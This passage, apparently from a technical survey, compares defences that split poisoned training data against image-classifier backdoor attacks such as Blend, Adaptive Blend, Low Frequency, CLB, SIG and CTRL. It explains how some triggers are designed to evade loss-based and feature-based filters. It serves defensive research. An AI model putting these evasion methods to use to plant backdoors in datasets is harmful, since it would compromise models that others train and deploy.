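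These results do not show that 0.2% is a safe limit. The face-recognition attack described earlier succeeded with about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, a rate of less than 0.01%. One possible explanation for the difference is that HARVEY and ABCS catch the images whose trigger the model learns most easily. The poisoned images they miss may therefore be the ones from which the model learns the trigger least well, and the same number chosen at random from the poison could do more harm.

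How much error retraining can tolerate also depends on the network. On GTSRB with the Blend attack, the residual rate after D-ST was about 1.9% for both networks, but the ASR was 41% for ResNet-18 and 99% for WRN16-1.

A few of Chen, Wu and Zhou's results fit poorly with the table. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by IAB, they found that DBD missed almost 2,000 of 2,500 poisoned images, a residual rate of 7.9%, yet the final ASR was only 8.5%. For Refool, an attack that adds a faint reflection to the image, ASD missed about 380 poisoned images and the ASR was 0.7%. Both defences redo the split as they train, so the split the researchers measured may differ from the ones used to train the final model. If so, a single residual rate is a poor guide to what these two methods trained on.

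### Poisoned seed samples

A direct way to measure tolerance is to put a known number of poisoned images among the trusted ones. Gao and colleagues did this with the hundred seed samples that ASD uses to start its split:

| Poisoned seeds | BadNets ASR | Blend ASR | WaNet ASR | CLB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
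| 3 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 5.4% | 98.9% |

With up to three poisoned seeds, the defence worked against all four attacks. With four poisoned seeds, it failed completely against Blend and CLB but still worked against BadNets and WaNet. Accuracy stayed above 93% in both failures, so a defender checking only accuracy would not have noticed them.

The sudden jump fits a procedure that builds on its own results. If the poisoned seeds teach the model the trigger, other poisoned images get a low loss, enter the kept set and train the model further on the trigger. Otherwise, they keep a high loss and stay out. This doesn't explain why Blend did harm while BadNets, with its simple patch, did not. The published table gives one figure per setting, with no spread, so the exact threshold of four could be partly due to chance.

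Poisoned images carry the target label, so if four of the hundred seeds are poisoned, all four are in the target class. In these tests the target was class 3, which is "cat" in CIFAR-10. ASD takes ten seeds per class, so four of the ten "cat" seeds were presumably poisoned.

A defender who drew seeds at random without checking them could easily get that many. In the running example, where a third of the images labelled "cat" are poisoned, ten random draws have about a 44% chance of including at least four poisoned images. ASD therefore still needs a person to check the seeds, though it can tolerate a few mistakes by that person.

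### Published results disagree

Four papers tested DBD against Blend on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, and reached very different results:

| Study | Poisoning rate | Target class | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 5% | 3 (cat) | 91.7% | 0.7% |
| Chen, Wu and Zhou | 5% | 0 (airplane) | 92.2% | 1.7% |
| *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* | 5% | 0 (airplane) | 93.1% | 7.3% |
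| Zhao and Wressnegger | 10% | 0 (airplane) | 90.3% | 99.9% |

Taken alone, Gao and colleagues' paper suggests that DBD stops this attack, while Zhao and Wressnegger's suggests that it is useless.

The splits differ between studies as much as the final models do. Chen, Wu and Zhou found that DBD caught 99.4% of the Blend-poisoned images, leaving about 14 in the kept half. Zhao and Wressnegger found that it caught 41.9%, leaving about 2,900.

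The poisoning rate alone does not explain why DBD's results vary. The one complete failure came at 10%, but the same paper reports an ASR of only 7.8% at that rate with the smaller WRN16-1, where DBD caught 91% of the poison. Nor does the target class alone explain the variation, since three of the papers used class 0 and their results range from 1.7% to 99.9%.

The attacks share a name but were not identical. Zhao and Wressnegger mixed in a Hello Kitty picture at 10% opacity, while Chen, Wu and Zhou used a pattern of random pixels. Tuning is a less likely cause here, because all four papers used DBD's published settings or code.

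Another possible cause is how a program applies the poison. Chen, Wu and Zhou poisoned CIFAR-10 once and stored the result. They note that some implementations instead add triggers during training, batch by batch, so that over time almost any image may have appeared with a trigger. The defence then has no fixed set of poisoned images to find. They warn that this can strongly affect the results of isolation methods, but they do not say which earlier papers this applies to.

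None of the four papers reports an experiment that changes these factors one at a time for DBD, so the cause remains unknown. The papers disagree about DBD's performance against IAB as well as Blend. For IAB, they report ASRs of 100%, 8.5%, 99.8% and 83.2%, in the order of the table.

The studies did tune ABL differently. Gao and colleagues searched for the best settings for each attack and found an ASR of 2.2% for WaNet. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values of the loss threshold and still got 55.8%. In their later ABCS tests, they fixed the threshold at 0.5 and got 60.0% on average. Chen, Wu and Zhou ran the public code and got 2.2%.

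A method can also score better in the paper that introduced it than in later tests. WaNet's ASR against ASD was 1.7% in the ASD paper, 2.3% in the tests of Chen, Wu and Zhou, and 17.3% in the ABCS tests. Against HARVEY on GTSRB, WaNet's ASR was 0% in the original tests, but averaged 7.1% when HARVEY's developers tested it again with 5% poison instead of 10%.

Still, some failures are consistent across the papers. On GTSRB with Blend, three papers report an ASR above 99% for DBD with ResNet-18, at poisoning rates of both 5% and 10%. Two of the three are by Zhao and Wressnegger, so the failure was found by two separate teams, which is still stronger evidence than a low ASR from one team.

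All four comparisons come from researchers proposing their own defence, and each time that defence came out best on average. Shared code would remove some of the differences. The ABCS tests used BackdoorBench, a public benchmark from 2022 that provides implementations of attacks and defences, for the Low Frequency triggers and for ISSBA, an attack that generates a separate trigger for each image. But the ABCS researchers still chose the attacks, poisoning rate and target class used to test the training-time defences.

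### Variation between runs

Even with the same code and data, a defence can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. (It has nothing to do with seed samples.) The ABCS paper repeated each test on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with five random seeds, and reports the average and the standard deviation:

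| Defence | Attack and dataset | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 59.99% ± 48.83 |
| ABL | BadNets, GTSRB | 53.13% ± 50.23 |
| ABL | IAB, GTSRB | 20.74% ± 43.91 |
| ASD | WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 17.29% ± 21.24 |
| V&B | IAB, CIFAR-10 | 13.85% ± 28.85 |
| HARVEY | WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.79% ± 0.93 |
| ABCS | WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89% ± 0.16 |

As with HARVEY and the Low Frequency attack, the largest deviations suggest that some runs succeeded and others failed. ABL's figures for WaNet are consistent with three runs that failed almost completely and two that mostly worked. For IAB on GTSRB, the figures are consistent with one run with an ASR near 99% and four near 1%.

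This may account for part of the disagreement about ABL. Teams that each ran it once against WaNet could have accurately reported an ASR near zero or near 100%. The same explanation is weaker for DBD and Blend, because DBD's standard deviation in the ABCS tests was only 3.2 points. However, those tests used a poisoning rate of 5%, and DBD could be less stable at 10%.

A defender normally trains the final model once, so the chance of a complete failure matters more than the average. Five runs are too few to estimate that chance well. A method that failed in 45% of runs would still have no failures in five runs about one time in twenty. The evidence for ABCS is stronger, because its averages and deviations on CIFAR-10 rule out a complete failure in any of the 40 runs, which covered eight attacks. If all the attacks were equally hard, a failure rate above about 7% would be unlikely, but they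 are not, so the rate for the hardest one could be higher.

The defender cannot measure the ASR without knowing the trigger, so repeating the whole defence and choosing the best model would not solve the problem. Clean accuracy is no substitute for the ASR, as the failures with poisoned seeds show.

### Rare and common poison

A lower poisoning rate makes poisoned images harder to tell from clean ones, because the model learns the trigger more slowly, but it also leaves fewer of them to catch. If retraining can tolerate 50 poisoned images in the kept set, the split needs a recall of 90% when 1% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned (500 images) and 99.5% when 20% is poisoned (10,000 images).

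In the ABCS tests, the final models had a minimal attack success rate at poisoning rates of 5% or more. At 1%, the difference in loss between clean and poisoned images was smaller in the first epochs, and a few more poisoned images got into the kept set. The attack success rate rose slightly but stayed below 5%.

Chen, Wu and Zhou tested PIPD at higher rates. Its recall for Blend fell as the rate went up, so the number of missed images grew quickly:

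| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Recall needed to miss at most 50 | PIPD's recall for Blend | Missed by PIPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 98.0% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 99.0% | 99.62% | 19 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 99.5% | 99.04% | 96 |
| 30% | 15,000 | 99.7% | 98.66% | 201 |

A recall of 98.66% looks almost as good as 99.62%, but it leaves ten times as many poisoned images.

At 20%, the missed images apparently did not restore the backdoor, since PIPD's ASR for Blend was about 0.7% after three to five rounds. PIPD's final training gives it some protection that simple discarding lacks, because the thousands of correctly caught images can counteract the hundred or so that the split missed. PIPD trains normally on the kept set and raises the loss on the suspects, as ABL does, but only on suspects that the model still assigns to their given label. Once the model stops classifying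 a triggered ship as a "cat", that image no longer affects training. When Chen, Wu and Zhou applied both kinds of unlearning to the same split, PIPD's kept accuracy high, while ABL's lowered it sharply as the ASR fell.

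## Why do blended triggers survive some splits?

To make a blended trigger, the attacker mixes a second picture faintly into the whole of the first. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. For each pixel, the attacker computes

x′ = (1 − a)x + at

where x is the original brightness, t is the brightness of the trigger picture at the same point, and a is the opacity. Suppose a pixel in the sky above a ship has a brightness of 200 on the 255-step scale, and the trigger picture has 50 there. At an opacity of 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185, so the pixel gets 15 steps darker. The change always equals a(t − x), so at this opacity no pixel can move by more than about 25 steps.

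The ship is still easy to recognise. Where the trigger picture is even, two neighbouring pixels that differed by 100 steps now differ by 90, so nearly all the original edges and colours remain. A small patch also leaves most of the picture unchanged, since a 2-by-2 square covers only 4 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. But those four pixels have the same values in every poisoned image, which makes them a very reliable clue. The value of a blended pixel depends mostly on the photograph. If photographs typically vary by 60 steps at that pixel and the trigger shifts the value by 10 or 15, the pixel is weak evidence of the trigger. The network has to combine evidence from many pixels, which may take more examples or more training.

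The number of poisoned images an attacker needs fits this explanation. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) poisoned only 150 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.3% of the training set. The patch attack BadNets reached an ASR of 99.9%. Blend reached 89.0%, even at 20% opacity, and 69.7% with 50 images.

### Where the scores overlap

A trigger that the network learns slowly gives a weaker loss signal. Qi and colleagues tried ABL's isolation step on the same poisoned sets. The 500 images it selected included about 21 of the 150 poisoned images for BadNets but only two for Blend. A random selection of 500 would include one or two, so ABL did little better than chance on Blend.

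Poisoning more of the training set strengthens the signal but doesn't make it fully reliable. When Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with Blend and trained a network on the whole set, most of the images with the lowest loss were poisoned. Some clean images had equally low losses, however, so no single cut-off could separate the two groups. HARVEY overcomes this by splitting the data repeatedly, and it kept Blend's attack success rate (ASR) below 1% on all three datasets in that study.

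The model's reaction to a changed image can also fail to identify poisoned images. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the blended trigger was random noise, D-ST caught only 3.4% of the Blend images, and the final model had an ASR of 97.6%. D-ST caught all the BadNets images and 92% of the WaNet ones. A WaNet warp also affects the whole image, so the blended trigger's coverage alone cannot explain why D-ST missed it. On CIFAR-10, D-ST caught nearly all the Blend images, but only by setting aside about two thirds of the training set.

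With blended triggers, the features of clean and poisoned images also overlap more. Qi and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how distinctly a trained network separates the clean and poisoned images of the target class. The score was 0.47 for BadNets and 0.26 for Blend, the lowest of the six existing attacks they compared. This made Blend a natural starting point for an attack designed to avoid separation.

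### How Adaptive Blend avoids forming a cluster

Methods that look for outliers in a network's features assume that poisoned images form a separate group within the target class. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why they usually do. First, to classify a ship as a cat, the network has to override everything that makes the picture look like a ship, so it learns a very strong response to the trigger, and only poisoned images produce that response. Second, the network can fit every poisoned image with a simple rule that depends only on the trigger, so training doesn't force it to represent poisoned ships and real cats in similar ways.

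Adaptive Blend weakens both effects by adding images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Some ships with the trigger are labelled "cat" and others "ship". A network that output "cat" whenever it detected the trigger would misclassify the second group. To fit both groups, the network has to respond less strongly to the trigger and also use the rest of the image. The features of a poisoned ship then reflect both the trigger and the ship, so they stand out less clearly.

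The correctly labelled images also weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. Adaptive Blend compensates by using a fainter trigger in training, with random parts missing from each image, and showing the full trigger only to the finished model. Even if the model responds only modestly to half the trigger, its response to the whole trigger can be strong enough for the attack to work. Because different parts are missing from different images, the poisoned images also resemble each other less, which scatters them further among the clean ones.

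Both the weakened triggers and the correctly labelled images matter. With the weakened triggers alone, SPECTRE, which uses robust estimates of normal variation, still caught 67% of the poison. With the correctly labelled images alone, it caught 28%, but the attack was much weaker, with an ASR of 52% before any defence. With both, SPECTRE caught 7% and the ASR before the defence was 76.5%. The attacker gives up some strength for concealment, since plain Blend reached an ASR of 89.0% with the same number of mislabelled images.

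### Tests of feature-based filters

Qi and colleagues ran four filters on CIFAR-10. Besides spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE, they used SCAn, a 2021 method that tests whether the features of a class look like one group or two. Each attack had 150 mislabelled images, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Filter | Blend images caught | ASR after retraining | Adaptive Blend images caught | ASR after retraining |
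|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.0% | – | 76.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 58.6% | 13.3% | 62.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 87.8% | 0% | 76.0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 87.8% | 0% | 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 5.7% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Two of the filters missed even plain Blend, so only spectral signatures and SPECTRE show what the adaptive design adds. SPECTRE missed about five poisoned images with plain Blend and about 140 with the adaptive version. The tests also favoured the filters. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE used the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know, to set how many images to remove. When the result depended on whether the network had trained on randomly shifted and flipped images, the researchers reported whichever version helped the defence more.

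Adaptive Blend used 300 altered images in total, counting the correctly labelled ones, while plain Blend used 150. This difference doesn't seem to explain why Adaptive Blend is harder to find, because doubling plain Blend to 300 made it easier to find. SPECTRE then caught 98.7% of the poison, SCAn 94.7% and activation clustering 85.3%.

The concealment has limits. When Qi and colleagues increased the mislabelled images to 1,000, or 2% of the set, the filters did much better, because so many examples of the trigger taught the network a strong response despite the correctly labelled images. Even with 150 mislabelled images, the features of poisoned and clean images still differed, though they lay much closer together than under plain Blend. A linear classifier could find a boundary between the two groups when it was given labels for which images were poisoned, but a filter has to find that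 boundary without those labels.

The results also depended on the network and dataset. With VGG-16, an older and larger network, spectral signatures caught 59% of the Adaptive Blend images, compared with 3% for MobileNetV2. On Imagenette, SPECTRE caught every plain Blend image and no adaptive ones. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, it caught no images of either kind.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that finding backdoored examples is not a well-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack. Every defence therefore depends on such an assumption, stated or not. Separation in the features is a good assumption for many attacks, but an attacker who knows a defender relies on it can break it. Methods that split by loss or entropy make a different assumption, and Adaptive Blend was not designed to evade them.

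### The 2026 comparison

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* tested both versions of Blend against defences that split the data during training. One, The Victim and the Beneficiary (V&B), resembles HARVEY in its first stage. It uses a deliberately backdoored model, the victim, to identify suspicious images, and trains a clean model, the beneficiary, on the rest. It finishes with semi-supervised training on both sets of images.

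The attacker poisoned 5% of each training set. Plain Blend used an opacity of 10% throughout. Adaptive Blend used 15% in training, with half the trigger missing from each image, and the full trigger at 20% in testing. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of at least 95%. These are the averages over five runs with a ResNet-18:

| Defence | Blend, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive Blend, CIFAR-10 | Blend, GTSRB | Adaptive Blend, GTSRB |
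|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 34.98% | 62.35% | 94.96% | 0.22% |
| DBD | 7.25% | 6.06% | 99.74% | 80.29% |
| ASD | 5.50% | 34.84% | Not reported | Not reported |
| V&B | 0.94% | 96.03% | 98.01% | 98.55% |
| HARVEY | 0.92% | 75.42% | 0.05% | 96.66% |
| ABCS | 0.77% | 5.71% | 0.40% | 7.94% |

On CIFAR-10, HARVEY, V&B and ABCS all reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of plain Blend to the level of a model without a backdoor. Only ABCS came close to this on Adaptive Blend. HARVEY failed consistently. The standard deviation across its five runs was 3.9 points, so none of them can have ended with an ASR much below 68%. V&B left the backdoor almost intact.

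In training, the visible parts of the adaptive trigger had 15% opacity, compared with 10% for the plain trigger, so faintness cannot be the main reason HARVEY and V&B failed. The correctly labelled images and the missing pieces of the trigger are more likely causes, because both make the trigger a less reliable clue to the label.

Clean accuracy was a poor indicator of whether a backdoor had survived. Under Adaptive Blend, the models from HARVEY, V&B and ABCS were all more than 92% accurate on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY's models averaged 93.6% with the backdoor still working, compared with 94.1% when HARVEY had removed plain Blend. The gap was wider on GTSRB, where the averages were 95.0% and 98.0%. A defender might notice a drop of three points, but would have no reason to blame a surviving backdoor, because discarding too many clean images in the split also lowers accuracy.

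### Why the methods fail differently

The assumptions behind each split may explain most of the CIFAR-10 results, although no experiment has tested this directly. HARVEY and V&B both depend on a model that learns the poison before it learns most clean images. If some images with the trigger are labelled "cat" and others "ship", the trigger alone no longer predicts the label, and the model needs longer to fit the mislabelled images. Their loss may then be no lower than that of an ordinary clean image when the defence makes its first split, and HARVEY's later rounds reinforce the resulting error.

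ASD's last step works only if a copy of its model can learn the trigger in one epoch. If the copy takes longer to learn a poisoned image, the image looks like a hard clean one, and ASD adds it to the kept set. This fits the rise in attack success rate from 5.5% with plain Blend to 34.8% with its adaptive version.

DBD treats an image as suspect when its label does not fit what the picture shows. The label "cat" does not fit a ship, whether or not other ships with the trigger are correctly labelled, so the adaptive design should make little difference. On CIFAR-10, the test could not detect a difference between Adaptive Blend (6.1% ASR) and plain Blend (7.3%).

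But DBD's success did not carry over to other datasets. Against DBD, Adaptive Blend had an ASR of 80% on GTSRB and 99% on Tiny-ImageNet, and plain Blend's ASR was at least as high on both. Other tests of DBD against plain Blend on CIFAR-10 also gave widely different results, so DBD's 6% is weaker evidence than the small spread between runs suggests.

Several methods do poorly on GTSRB even under plain Blend. Networks learn its traffic signs more easily than the objects in CIFAR-10, so the trigger stands out less as the easier thing to learn. This may explain why ABL and V&B fail there, since both rely on that difference. It doesn't explain why ABL stopped Adaptive Blend on the same dataset, with an ASR of 0.2%. That result held across all five runs, but there is nothing in ABL's design that would lead us to expect it.

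### What 150 missed images do

Under Adaptive Blend, ABCS kept 56.03% of CIFAR-10, or about 28,000 images, and 0.54% of those were poisoned. About 150 of the original 2,500 poisoned images therefore remained, so the split excluded 94% of them. The 0.54% residual poison rate was the highest among the eight attacks in the study. Under plain Blend, the rate rounded to 0.00%.

The scoring rule may explain why some poisoned images survive. ABCS keeps the images on which the model stays uncertain longest. If images with the trigger have conflicting labels, the model may split its probability between "ship" and "cat" for longer, so that a poisoned image scores as high as a difficult clean one. Averaging over 40 epochs evidently limits this effect, since 94% of the poisoned images still ranked too low to be kept.

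The 150 images that ABCS missed did surprisingly little harm. ABCS ended with an ASR of 5.7%, while D-ST missed only about 70 Blend images in the tests described earlier and ended with 55%. One difference is that D-ST also used its suspect images in training. Another is that each image ABCS missed carried only half the trigger.

Some of the 5.7% may not come from a backdoor. Mixing 20% of another picture into a test image makes it harder to recognise, so the model will sometimes mistake it for the target class by chance. In tests by Qi and colleagues, which used the same opacity and target class, SPECTRE left about five plain Blend images out of 150, and the retrained model still had an ASR of 5.7%. For BadNets, the ASR after SPECTRE was 0.8%. If five images were too few to plant a backdoor, an ASR of around 5% could be close to the minimum for this trigger on CIFAR-10, and both ABCS and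 DBD would have nearly reached it.

That explanation is less convincing for GTSRB, where ABCS ended at 7.9% and ABL at 0.2%. The full trigger evidently need not cause so many mistakes on traffic signs, although ABL also trains the model away from the target label, which could push the figure below that of a clean model. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* calls its defence against Adaptive Blend suboptimal. With three other networks on CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 7.3% and 9.0%, and rose to 11.7% when the attacker put the trigger on the images with the highest cumulative entropy. Testing the full trigger on models trained only on clean data would show how much of each figure is due to the backdoor.

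### The low-frequency trigger

The Low Frequency attack, from 2021, also spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Frequency here is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The edge of a patch is an abrupt change, so it contains high frequencies, while a gradual shadow across a wall contains mostly low ones. A trigger made only of low frequencies has no edges and can resemble ordinary variation in lighting.

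It doesn't need correctly labelled images or missing pieces to cause problems. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* reports these ASRs, with standard deviations over five runs, or three for Tiny-ImageNet:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | 96.69% ± 1.93 | 27.45% ± 9.53 | 96.04% ± 0.75 |
| V&B | 57.34% ± 41.79 | 98.15% ± 2.29 | 17.87% ± 13.74 |
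| HARVEY | 39.63% ± 50.98 | 99.83% ± 0.20 | 79.33% ± 17.97 |
| ABCS | 3.04% ± 0.55 | 1.52% ± 1.69 | 0.18% ± 0.15 |

On CIFAR-10, HARVEY's average is 39.63% for Low Frequency and 75.42% for Adaptive Blend. Adaptive Blend kept most of its strength in every run, whereas the Low Frequency average combines runs where HARVEY largely succeeded with runs where it largely failed. On GTSRB, HARVEY failed against Low Frequency every time.

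On CIFAR-10, DBD stopped Adaptive Blend but failed against Low Frequency. A smooth pattern like Low Frequency's survives cropping because any part of the image contains some of it, and perhaps the network learns to represent it even without labels. Plain Blend also survives cropping, though, so this can be only part of the explanation. ASD did fairly well against Low Frequency there, with an ASR of 5.7%.

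### Which blended attacks remain hard

Plain Blend is no longer hard for the best splitting methods when 5% or more of the data is poisoned. HARVEY and ABCS stopped it on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. Even with 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, HARVEY kept the ASR at 0.06%, although accuracy fell to 89.6%. Blend remains hard for DBD on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, and for ABL and V&B on GTSRB.

Adaptive Blend is hard to stop with HARVEY or V&B on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with ASD on CIFAR-10, and with feature-based filters when the poison is rare. HARVEY's failure is especially credible because its own developers reported it. They also developed ABCS, the only method in the comparison that held all three attacks below 10% on both datasets, so another team still needs to confirm that result.

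The studies also tested different defences at different poisoning rates, which leaves a gap. Qi and colleagues hid Adaptive Blend from feature-based filters with 150 mislabelled images, but found that concealment was already breaking down at 1,000. The 2026 comparison used 5% poison, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, and did not include those filters, which might have done better than HARVEY at that rate. ABCS has results only for poisoning rates of 1% and above. At 0.3%, or 150 images on CIFAR-10, the model would have fewer examples of a trigger that is already slow to learn, and a split based on early certainty could miss a larger share of them.

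## Why are clean-label poisons hard to find?

In a dirty-label attack, each poisoned picture has the wrong label, and several defences rely on that mismatch. A clean-label attacker avoids it by altering only pictures that are already labelled correctly. To make a model classify pictures with a square as "cat", the attacker leaves the ship pictures unchanged and adds the square to, say, 2,500 of the 5,000 real cat pictures.

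A clean-label poison has the correct label, so a model trained on trusted images will tend to predict that label. If the model gives a poisoned cat image a probability of 0.95 for "cat", the cross-entropy is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, which is normal for an unaltered cat image. ASD and DBD flag images with a high loss, so they would not flag this one. Removing its label doesn't help much either, because semi-supervised training will assign it the label "cat" again.

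Even a perfect split removes correctly labelled images when the poison is clean-label. If half of the 5,000 cat images are poisoned, removing them leaves only 2,500, whereas removing ships mislabelled as cats would leave all 5,000. On CIFAR-10, a model can still be accurate after losing half a class. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, ABCS excluded all the CLB poison, which was half of the target class, and still reached 94.5% accuracy, the same as with no defence.

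Accuracy falls much further when the attacker alters the whole class. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* includes tests with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, which is as many images as the target class contains. For two of its three clean-label attacks, accuracy was about 84.5% before the defence and 84.4% after it, compared with more than 93% at lower poisoning rates. A loss of nine points is about what would result if the model misclassified almost all the ordinary images in one of the ten classes. No split can repair this, because the training set has no unaltered examples of that class.

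### How attackers make the trigger matter

A network can learn to label a cat "cat" from its ears and whiskers, so it doesn't need the trigger square as it does with a mislabelled ship. A clean-label attacker therefore needs some way to make the network learn the trigger as well.

CLB, which other papers call the label-consistent attack and abbreviate to LC or LCBD, makes the rest of the picture harder to use. In its usual form, the attacker takes a trained classifier and looks for a small change δ to each image x that raises the loss on the correct label y as much as possible:

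maximise L(x + δ, y), with the size of δ at most ε

The attacker adds noise to pictures of cats, then adds a patch. The noise hides much of what a network would normally use to recognise a cat, while the patch stays easy for the network to detect. Another version of the attack uses an image generator to partly blend each cat picture with one from a different class.

SIG leaves the cat recognisable and adds a faint wave to the whole image. At column j of an image m pixels wide, the change in brightness is

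Δ sin(2πjf/m)

With f = 6 and a width of 32 pixels, six pairs of light and dark stripes cross the image, each pair a little over five pixels wide. *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) used a strength Δ of 20 brightness steps in training and 80 in testing. The attacker can use a stronger trigger in testing because nobody inspects those images for poison.

CTRL also hides a faint pattern in the image by changing particular frequencies. It targets self-supervised learning, which DBD uses to keep the backdoor out of the features.

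In Narcissus, the attacker optimises the trigger instead of the pictures, adjusting a faint pattern until a classifier treats it as strong evidence for the target class. If that class is "cat", the pattern looks like noise to a person but affects a network much as very typical cat features do. Adding it to real cat pictures strengthens something the network would learn anyway, so the attack can work with far fewer altered images than CLB or SIG.

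### CLB on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

CLB is the clean-label attack that splitting papers test most often, and most recent defences now stop it on CIFAR-10. Two sets of tests poisoned half of the target class and trained a ResNet-18. The 2025 figures come from Zhao and Wressnegger, and the 2026 ones, averaged over five runs, from the ABCS paper:

| Defence | ASR, 2025 tests | ASR, 2026 tests | Clean accuracy, 2026 tests |
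|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 0.84% | 1.46% ± 1.36 | 85.75% |
| DBD | 100% | 3.85% ± 6.24 | 91.85% |
| CBD | 0.19% | 14.71% ± 32.90 | 89.11% |
| V&B | Not tested | 1.06% ± 0.34 | 94.23% |
| HARVEY | 0.49% | 0.45% ± 0.08 | 93.86% |
| ABCS | Not tested | 0.88% ± 0.10 | 94.51% |

CBD, a 2023 defence, is meant to suppress the backdoor during training without removing any images. Its average attack success rate (ASR) in 2026 is consistent with four runs near zero and one near 74%. The deviations for V&B, HARVEY and ABCS are too small for any of their runs to have failed.

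DBD's results disagree as widely as they did for Blend. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of no more than 1.7% with a quarter of the class poisoned. The CLIP-guided paper reported 98.3% with half the class poisoned, close to Zhao and Wressnegger's 100%. The 2026 tests also poisoned half the class but produced an ASR of 3.85%, so the amount of poison cannot fully explain the disagreement.

The ABCS paper left CLB out of its Tiny-ImageNet results because the attack did not work there, so the missing figure does not show that any defence succeeded. Half of a Tiny-ImageNet class is only 250 of the 100,000 images. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned all 500 images of the target class, and their undefended model reached an ASR of 99.99%.

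HARVEY cut the ASR to 0.00%, but its 99% recall means that it removed about 495 of the target class's 500 images. A model trained on the remaining five will rarely predict that class, with or without a trigger, so the low ASR is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks. Average accuracy doesn't reveal the damage, because one class in 200 makes up only 0.5% of the test images. In the same test, D-ST caught only about 23 of the 500 images and still ended with an ASR of 0.01%, so its split can't be what stopped the backdoor.

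### SIG and CTRL are harder for some methods

A defence that stops CLB may still fail against other clean-label attacks. The CLIP-guided paper tested CLB, SIG and CTRL on CIFAR-10 with half of the target class poisoned, and its results differ sharply between methods:

| Defence | CLB | SIG | CTRL | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 93.9% | 95.9% | 93.4–93.6% |
| DBD | 98.3% | 97.5% | 57.8% | 89.2–92.3% |
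| ASD | 9.8% | 99.5% | 89.3% | 91.2–92.2% |
| ABL | 5.2% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 82.1–88.2% |
| PIPD | 3.7% | 13.5% | 12.6% | 90.1–93.2% |
| CLIP-Guided Defence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 93.2–93.6% |

ABL and PIPD use an early-learning signal that doesn't depend on wrong labels. If half the cat images carry the same trigger, the network has an easy pattern to learn, even if the cats alone would have been enough for it to learn the class. ABL held the success rate of all three attacks to about 5% or less, but reduced accuracy by five to eleven points.

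ASD failed against SIG and CTRL but mostly stopped CLB. D-BR, a defence from the same 2022 paper as D-ST, shows a similar pattern, with ASRs of 1.7% for CLB, 49.6% for SIG and 98.3% for CTRL. CLB's noise may make it easier to detect. Noise computed to mislead one classifier often misleads others, so ASD's model may classify a CLB cat as a dog and give its correct label a high loss. SIG and CTRL leave the cat recognisable, so its label would not get a high loss. No experiment has tested this explanation, but if it is right, good results on CLB are weak evidence that a defence will stop clean-label attacks that leave the picture's content intact.

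### Adding an outside model

CLIP-Guided Defence (CGD) uses two models to check for both wrong labels and early learning. The outside model, CLIP, can classify photographs given only the names of the classes, without being trained for that task. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million images paired with text, but the tests used an open version trained on the public LAION-2B collection. The other model is the suspect model, an ordinary network trained on the poisoned data.

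For each training image, CGD calculates −log p for the given label under both models, using the suspect model as it was after five epochs. It then ranks all the images by each score on a scale from 0 to 1. With C for the rank under CLIP and M for the rank under the suspect model, the default rules are:

- keep an image if C ≤ 0.8 and M ≥ 0.2;
- suspect an image if C > 0.9 or M < 0.1;
- leave out the rest.

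An image of a ship with a square added and the label "cat" gets a high C because CLIP classifies it as a ship. A real cat with a faint wave added gets an ordinary C but a low M, because the suspect model learned the wave early. The paper's introduction describes suspects as images with both a high C and a low M, but its rule requires only one. Requiring both would miss most clean-label poison, because CLIP's classification usually matches a correct label.

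An experiment that split the data by one score at a time supports this account. Splitting by CLIP alone left an average attack success rate of 46.4% across CLB, SIG and CTRL, while splitting by the suspect model alone left 1.3%. But splitting by the suspect model alone left an average of 57.7% for a group of dirty-label attacks that includes WaNet and IAB. Using both scores brought the average for every group below 0.5%.

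The split is not precise. Each condition flags a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the suspect set contains between 5,000 and 10,000 images, and at most 2,500 of them are poisoned. Precision can't exceed 50%, and it will be nearer 25% if few images meet both conditions. CGD tolerates this because it unlearns the suspects gently. It fine-tunes the suspect model with the loss

R + 0.025 U + 0.0005 D

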